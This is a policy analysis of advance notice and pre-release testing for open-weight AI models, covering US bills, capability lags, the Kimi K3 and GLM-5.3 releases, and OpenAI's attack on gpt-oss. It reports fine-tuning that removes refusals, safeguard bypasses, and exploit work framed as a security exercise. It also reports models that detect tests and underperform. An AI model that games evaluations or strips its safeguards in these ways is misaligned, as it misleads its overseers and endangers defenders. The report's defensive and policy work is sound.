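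LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. They call it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

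Another House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Such an order would come too late for weights people had already downloaded.

### No release without a pass

MacCarthy wants a mandatory review that explicitly includes open-weight models, with a ban on any model that fails. He cites Meta to argue that the current exemption for them makes little sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and in August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the decision to publish would have spared the newer model the government's review.

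He would also make compliance a condition of access to the American market for both foreign and domestic models. That would give Moonshot a reason to submit its models, since American start-ups and larger companies use Chinese models widely. He doesn't set a deadline for the reviewers or say how long before an upload the developer must submit a model.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the centrist think tank Third Way, makes a similar case but does not mention open weights. Any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States would need an independent assessment of whether it is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the market. Either an approved private auditor or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could do the assessment. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants to raise it to at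 least $100 million a year.

Sexton's main example is an order of 12 June 2026 that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Officials issued it after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, and later lifted it without explaining why. He wants such decisions to be predictable, time-limited and as reversible as possible. Officials could reverse the Fable 5 order because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. They could also reverse a refusal to let a developer release open weights, but they could not undo a release, so a process that is fair for closed models would still need a stricter standard of proof before allowing weights to be uploaded.

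He also suggests giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. This would work well for open-weight models if the developer ran a hosted version for the defenders. Country B's grid operators could then use Alder's model to look for weak points before attackers had the weights.

In September, senators discussed giving the government the power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might get the power to ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

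The draft bill applied to the most advanced models, which Reuters associated with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies keep their best models closed, so the bill might not have covered any open-weight release at first. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which private auditors examine a model and the developer needs approval before release.

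Testing before internal use would help a great deal with open-weight models, because it could begin long before the weights are uploaded. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Moonshot kept releasing models as quickly as it replaced Kimi K3, it could release four more generations before the testing began. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills doesn't cover how any of the bills would treat open weights.

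None of the bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current session. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### Telling other countries

No government appears to have proposed that states warn each other before the release of an open-weight model. The closest proposals concern general cooperation. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to use compatible formats so that governments can share information quickly, mainly to respond after an unforeseen event. The NTIA recommended that the US government prioritize international cooperation, because restrictions on weights work poorly if countries don't agree on them.

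Özcan and colleagues hope that the network of national AI safety institutes can agree on common tests. They found no international consensus on open weights in 2025. That February, 64 signatories to a declaration at the Paris AI summit endorsed open-source AI for the public good, but the declaration didn't address the most advanced models separately. The United States and Britain didn't sign it.

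In August 2025, the United Nations set up a scientific panel to review evidence on AI and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss it. Neither is responsible for receiving notices of model releases.

MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could use the AI safety talks they planned to begin in September 2026 to cooperate on dangerous models, if they kept to narrow, technical aims. The two countries already work together against online scam centres. He argues that Washington weakens its position by exempting open models from review, because China then gains nothing from agreeing to common rules. His proposal for joint control of dangerous models doesn't include a duty to give notice.

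If the United States and China agreed to exchange notices, they would have little to share until each changed its own rules. The United States would have to add open-weight models to its review, and China would have to ask for a release date and test results on its registration form.

### What the proposals leave blank

The table shows the main proposals in rough order from notice to approval.

| Proposal | Who acts, and when | What they submit | After a bad result | Open weights named? |
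|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Developers, before public access | Facts about the model and any test results | Nothing automatic | Yes |
| Telecommunications agency's advice | Developers of models that meet set criteria, before the weights come out | Test results | Officials choose from several responses | Yes |
| Graduated release | Developers, before release | Evidence of safety | Restricted access or no release | Yes |
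| Antitrust exchange | Labs that want the protection, on a schedule | The model, for independent evaluation | No release until it passes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, by deployment | A public report; the largest also open their records to an auditor | Possible emergency order | Not in the official summary |
| Third Way's vetting | Frontier labs, before release | The model, for evaluation | No release | No |
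| MacCarthy's review | Developers of open and closed models, before release | A risk assessment | Ban | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers, before internal use or release | Access for government testers | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Not in published comparisons |
| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers, before release | The model, for a private auditor | No approval | Not in published comparisons |

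The phrase "before release" doesn't specify how far in advance. Trump's order has the clearest figure, 30 days, but that is the maximum lead time for a voluntary submission, so a company can submit its model closer to release or not at all. The FRONTIER Act's 45- and 90-day periods limit how long an order lasts and don't give officials any time before a company uploads its model.

What happens when officials don't answer matters just as much. Suppose Alder sends its test report to an understaffed office that hasn't opened it by the planned upload date. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, which forbids release only when the Commerce Secretary issues an order, Alder could upload the weights. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, Alder would have to wait, perhaps for months. Sexton warns that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A deadline for officials would solve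 Alder's problem only if the law also said whether a missed deadline counts as approval.

Most of the proposals also don't specify whether a hosted launch and a later upload are one release or two. A model could pass its review with filters that exist only on the company's servers, and the company could then publish the weights without those filters. A definition in a draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, treats open-weight release, open-source release, hosted access and installation on a device as separate ways of distributing a model. A law could use that definition to require a new filing whenever a developer moves from hosted access to open weights.

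Changes that other people make to a model are harder to deal with. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to define a substantial modification. McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring a full new entry when a version exceeds its predecessors by about 20% in size, computing, training data or a dangerous ability. Removing a model's safeguards barely changes the first three, but could raise its score on a test of dangerous abilities by much more than 20%. Whoever made the change would then have to file the entry, but that person may be an anonymous volunteer with no test results to report.

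## What would advance notice make possible?

Advance notice would give people time to prepare before anyone can download a model. This reduces harm only if they need more time than they already have and use it. The best open-weight models have recently matched closed models released about four to seven months earlier at cyberattacks, so defenders who can use the closed models often already have more warning than a 30-day notice would give. But with notice, defenders could also learn which model is coming and its release date, and might be able to test it first.

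### Who could act before the upload

Suppose Alder gives notice that it will publish the model that helps with attacks on power grids. The table lists who could respond and what they would need to know.

| Who | What they could do before the upload | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers, who write and repair programs | Fix the flaws the model can find and deliver the fixes sooner | Early access to the model, to run it on their own code |
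| Network defenders, such as a grid operator's security staff | Install waiting updates and take exposed equipment off the internet | The type of equipment at risk and the upload date |
| DNA-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order | Check orders and customers more strictly | The kinds of biological work the model makes easier |
| Governments | Test the model, warn others or ask Alder to wait | The upload date, access to a hosted version and a contact at the company |

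A notice that gives only the model's name and release date would help a government somewhat but do little for maintainers, who can't fix a flaw without knowing where it is. Early access of the kind Sexton wants for defenders of critical infrastructure would let maintainers look for flaws themselves.

The benefit to DNA-synthesis firms is harder to judge. In July 2026, CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on the American models it used for comparison. That gives the firms a reason to want a warning, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. Most of the evidence on timing comes from cyberattacks.

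### How far open-weight models lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag between closed and open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). For each open-weight model, testers looked for the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between the two releases.

The evaluation used 70 short tasks on skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

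The testers also had the models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyberattacks. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's model.

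For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The newer figure may slightly overstate the lag, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

AISI's comparison couldn't show how soon an open-weight model would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (working ways to break in through a software flaw) by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model can also build complete exploits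 by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* suggests that the lag persists with GLM-5.3, which it puts level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown since July. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the lower end of AISI's range.

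Open models lag closed ones in general ability by about four months on average, according to Epoch figures that Mozilla cites. Mozilla gets a similar lag, 4.4 months, from data on how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. The length of those tasks doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The series is too short for a firm forecast, but it's a reason not to rely on the lag lasting.

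### Ten days with Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. No law seems to have required the gap, but it acted as a short public notice period, and officials in two countries used the time to test the model.

Britain and the United States published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 exploit-writing tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

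Because Moonshot announced its release early, a company with a small, poorly defended network could learn, before the weights were due, that anyone with enough hardware might soon run a model able to attack it. By contrast, CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came after the model's release in June. However, testers could run only a few tests on Moonshot's model because of how Moonshot hosted it.

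The joint assessment included no request that Moonshot delay the upload. Its main finding was that K3 was far behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, which gave officials little reason to request a delay.

Other officials were more concerned about China's progress. The US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (24 July 2026). Chinese AI companies were also threatened with sanctions for stealing intellectual property. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

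Chatham House objected that such measures restrict who can have a model without changing its capabilities. A ban might have kept American companies from using K3, but it wouldn't have secured any of the networks K3 could be used to attack. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Much less is publicly known about what software maintainers and network operators did during those ten days. The announcement included a date but no list of flaws to fix. Operators who took it seriously could have installed overdue updates, but they already had good reason to do that before K3 existed.

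### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai went further the following month. On 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai combined this voluntary standstill with early access for people who could use it.

Selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company also offered to scan maintainers' open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

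The delay seems to have done little to strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. But any flaws that maintainers fixed during the two weeks stayed fixed after the upload.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company that publishes weights can only decide who gets the model first and how much earlier they get it than everyone else.

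If Z.ai published the weights on schedule, its delay provided 14 of the 143 days of warning, or about a tenth. The other 129 days were between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3. Partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws since the spring and had found more than 10,000 in critical software.

A small water company outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to examine its own systems. It would benefit from its suppliers' fixes only after it installed the updates.

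### Fixes that haven't reached users

Maintainers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people still running the old version. This used to take considerable skill and time.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published on 30 October, describes attacks on the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the researchers gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to break into the browser.

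GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The result was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The researchers had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic environment for the attacks. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox and fixed the flaw on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent about another $100,000.

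Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding a working exploit is only one of several steps in a successful crime, and that the attacker must still set up a malicious website, for instance.

The study's most important result for prior notice is that the attack worked on one version after another. A month's warning would let Mozilla deliver every fix it had waiting, but new fixes would be waiting the week after the model's weights were uploaded. Maintainers would therefore have to use the warning to change how they release updates.

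Mozilla had already begun to do so, moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic post about attacks on flaws that already have a fix. Chrome now updates weekly too. But a week is longer than the two days GLM-5.3 needed, so Ament and colleagues advise maintainers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them.

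### Attackers using open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers take software built to test a company's defences, connect it to cheap open models or to closed models through illegal resellers, and let it search for weaknesses. Artex, the tool that has received the most attention, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

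The rise began shortly after Z.ai was due to release the GLM-5.3 weights, but that doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. The NCSC didn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones, and the attack software had also become widely available. It's also unclear how many of the attackers used recent models. A rule on new releases wouldn't affect attackers for whom older models are good enough.

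The figures also changed quickly. In September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported that experts hadn't seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws found. The NCSC's later finding may reflect incidents that victims took weeks to notice or report.

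Attackers were using weaknesses defenders already knew about, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections to a company's systems. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. Organisations could have prepared for these attacks without knowing when a particular model would be released. A notice might have prompted some of them to act, but many had presumably ignored years of similar advice.

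Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs. Advance notice wouldn't solve that problem. A hospital that knows when a model will be uploaded may still need weeks to test an update before installing it on its equipment.

Defenders already have a warning about what the next open-weight models could do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If both models are closed and open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model could match them between about April and July 2027.

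### An illustrative example

A simple calculation shows when a standstill would help. Suppose defenders gain access on day 0 to a closed model that can find a certain set of flaws, and need P days to fix them. An open-weight model with the same ability would come out on day L, and a standstill delays it by a further N days. The number of days on which attackers have the open-weight model while the flaws remain is:

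Exposure = max(0, P − L − N)

The formula gives zero if defenders finish before the upload. The numbers in the table are invented, though the lag of 150 days, about five months, falls within AISI's range.

| Situation | P | L | N | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 180 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 days' notice without a standstill; defenders don't change their plans | 180 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
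| 30 days' notice without a standstill; defenders then work a third faster | 165 | 150 | 0 | 15 |
| Standstill that adds 30 days | 180 | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Fast defenders, no notice | 90 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow defenders, no notice | 400 | 150 | 0 | 250 |
| Slow defenders, standstill that adds 30 days | 400 | 150 | 30 | 220 |
| No lag, no notice | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| No lag, standstill that adds 30 days | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

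Notice without a standstill makes a difference only if it shortens P. In the third row, defenders learn on day 120 that the weights will be released on day 150. They have 60 days of work left but finish it in 45, which cuts the exposure from 30 days to 15. With only ten days' notice, they would have had less time to speed up before attackers got the model.

The standstill closes the gap completely for defenders who need between 150 and 180 days. Faster defenders are safe without it, because the lag gives them five times as long as the standstill would. Slow defenders remain exposed for more than seven months with or without it.

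N is the delay that the law adds, which can be shorter than the standstill. Moonshot waited eleven days after sales began before uploading K3.1 Pro, so a 30-day standstill starting on the first day of sales would have added 19 days. If Moonshot had filed its notice a month before the planned upload, the standstill would have added no delay.

L also differs between defenders. Someone who gets the closed model 60 days after Project Glasswing's partners has a lag of 90 days instead of 150. If that person needs 180 days to fix everything, the exposure is 90 days. Access on day 0 would shorten the exposure by 60 days, while a 30-day standstill would shorten it by 30. For these defenders, governments might achieve more by widening access to closed models than by delaying open ones.

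The calculation is least reliable where the work never ends, as with the patch gap, because each new fix creates something else to protect. It also treats defenders as fully exposed until they fix the last flaw, although sensible defenders would fix the worst flaws first. And it leaves out attackers who already use closed models through resellers, so exposure may start before day L.

A standstill would matter most if an open-weight model were the first to gain a dangerous ability. Defenders would have had no closed model to prepare with, and the lag would be zero. In the last row of the table, defenders use a hosted version of the model during the 30-day wait and finish half their work before the upload. Without that access, they would know the release date but have no model to prepare with, and might still need the full 60 days after the weights came out.

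## What can testing before release establish?

Testers can show quite convincingly that a model is dangerous, because one successful demonstration is enough. It is harder to show that an open-weight model is safe, because other people can change it after the tests. OpenAI dealt with this in 2025 by attacking its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights. Governments have also tested several Chinese open-weight models, but usually after their release.

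### The version an attacker would make

A company that hosts its model can test the system customers will use, including the filters and monitoring. Meta (2026) did this with Muse Spark 1.1, whose abilities reached Meta's "high risk" level in some areas before the company added protections. Meta released it in July because those protections reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". If Meta published the same weights, users could run them without the filters, so the "high risk" rating would be the relevant one.

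Testers of an open-weight model have to estimate how dangerous somebody else could make it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It points out that asking a model questions reveals only the minimum it can do. Testers get closer to the maximum by altering the model, although a real attacker may still do better.

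Test results depend on how capable an attacker the testers assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and groups with resources like the developer's. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, so Alder's testers should imitate at least such a team, even if country A worries mainly about amateurs.

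### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI tested the model in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in its risk framework. It left out the third, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from a dangerous level in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

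Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for the desired behaviour, to make three kinds of change:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.
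- **Biology.** They trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They also had it practise finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it trailed human experts most.
- **Cybersecurity.** They gave it 264 hacking puzzles and the software to work on them, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

In biology, they compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

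The attack clearly improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The attacked model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outscored other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

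The researchers didn't alter the rival open-weight models to make them more dangerous, and altered versions may be more capable than the models' scores suggest. The study may therefore overstate the risk that gpt-oss added. It also didn't establish how dangerous the models already in circulation could become.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but might well be noticed on a live network.

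OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity, so the study couldn't show whether gpt-oss was ahead of other open-weight models. Later figures from CAISI suggest it was ahead of DeepSeek's. The unaltered gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 35.5% for R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and R1-0528 scored 36.0%.

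The study also tested one of OpenAI's own precautions, which was to roughly halve some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The reduction apparently had much less effect than the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

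### The delays and the outside review

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after two delays. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the release because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. One reason he gave for caution was that weights cannot be withdrawn once they are published.

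OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its method. One of them, the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. OpenAI took up most of the recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of the six for additional tests.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which would fit within a 30-day standstill. It didn't ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft study and the final one but did not change its conclusions.

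METR's main unresolved concern was how bad a result would have to be to count as a failure. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had tested the model, but not whether the model had passed.

### Other developers' tests in 2026

The closest equivalent is the test of Inkling and Inkling-Small described in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in the same fields, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse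 and the safety of vulnerable users.

Thinking Machines found that the altered models gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and released the weights. The published account gives conclusions but no scores. It describes training the models to comply, but not training them to get better at the dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did. The testing is therefore good evidence of what happens when someone removes the refusals, but weaker evidence of what a well-funded group could add.

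In August, Meta released *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model that Fortune (2026) presents as part of the company's renewed campaign for American open models. The model's card covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. In 2025, Meta left hostile fine-tuning out of its assessment of another open-weight model, Code World Model, because it assumed that people misusing the model wouldn't be experts in language models. That may be true of most individual users, but they can download a version that an expert has altered.

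The Chinese lab Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August after delaying them two weeks for extra safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

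Tse and colleagues don't mention a fine-tuning attack in their account of the release. In November, Z.ai endorsed the framework under which such attacks are necessary, so its next major release will be a better test of whether the company follows it.

### Government tests, mostly after release

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. R1, the oldest model evaluated, had been available for eight months by then. The table compares the newest model in that evaluation with later ones.

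| Model | Weights public | Results published | Time between | A main finding | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 6 weeks | 40.0% on Cybench; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | CAISI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Also 40.0% on Cybench | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A few weeks at most | About 8 months behind the best American models | CAISI |
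| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | At least 3 weeks | Cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days before the deadline | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 20 days | The most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks | CAISI, cited by Fasano and colleagues |

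If testers had received each model 30 days before its upload and worked at the same pace, the GLM-5.3 results would have appeared ten days before the weights, and the Kimi K2 Thinking results six days after. These are rough estimates, because testers may have started late or spent much of the time writing and checking their reports.

Officials can work faster if they test less. The Kimi K3 results appeared about a week after Moonshot unveiled the model, but UK AISI and CAISI estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks. The assessment didn't cover biology. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which was running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

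Officials may have a model's weights and still not run a worst-case test. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, but left its refusal training in place. This probably made little difference to the cyber results, because GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. Refusal training matters more in biology tests, where refusals can hide what information a model could provide. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

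Testers need to fine-tune the model, so early access to an ordinary hosted version wouldn't be enough. A Chinese company is unlikely to give the American government unpublished weights, but it could let testers fine-tune the model on its own servers. Thinking Machines already sells a service like this, called Tinker. The company would keep the weights, but the testers would have to reveal their methods and data to it.

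### Better training and tools after the test

GLM-5.3 shows how much an existing model can improve. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes its gains to later training, according to TechNode (2026). Z.ai reported that scores on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 (Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier. A test before its release could have measured that version accurately and still missed what more training would do.

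Z.ai had its own staff, data and training environments, which few outsiders could match. But its result is very different from OpenAI's, where extra cyber training hardly changed gpt-oss's scores. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, which the extra training didn't fix. One failed attempt to raise a model's cyber ability therefore can't show that a different method, or the same method on a better model, would fail too.

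People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. OpenAI's testers ran gpt-oss with fairly simple software, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which dividing a task among several AI agents improved performance. An attacker in 2027 could run a 2025 model with tools that didn't exist when its developer tested it.

Two months after GLM-5.3's release, outside researchers were still learning what it could do. On 29 October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A day later, Epoch AI published its Firefox attacks, on which it had spent more than $100,000. Few developers would put that much work into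 one browser during a two-week delay.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change. A developer can run these tests on its own versions, but it won't know about most of the changes other people make. Government testers could partly make up for this by retesting widely used open-weight models as tools improve and warning defenders about what they find.

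### Models that recognise a test

Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that detects a test might refuse more often or perform below its real ability, leading testers to underestimate the danger. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) similarly found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

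Hostile fine-tuning probably helps reveal hidden abilities, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the task. It is less useful for finding behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation, since testers may never try the right one.

### Who chooses the tests

Developers' own results can overstate their models' abilities. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on the answers to those.

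When a test measures danger, a developer has the opposite incentive, because a low score makes release easier. It can leave out a field or put little effort into the attack. Z.ai published no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2, although CAISI thought the model was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time. If Alder had tested only for biological risks, its report would have been accurate but would have missed the danger to power grids.

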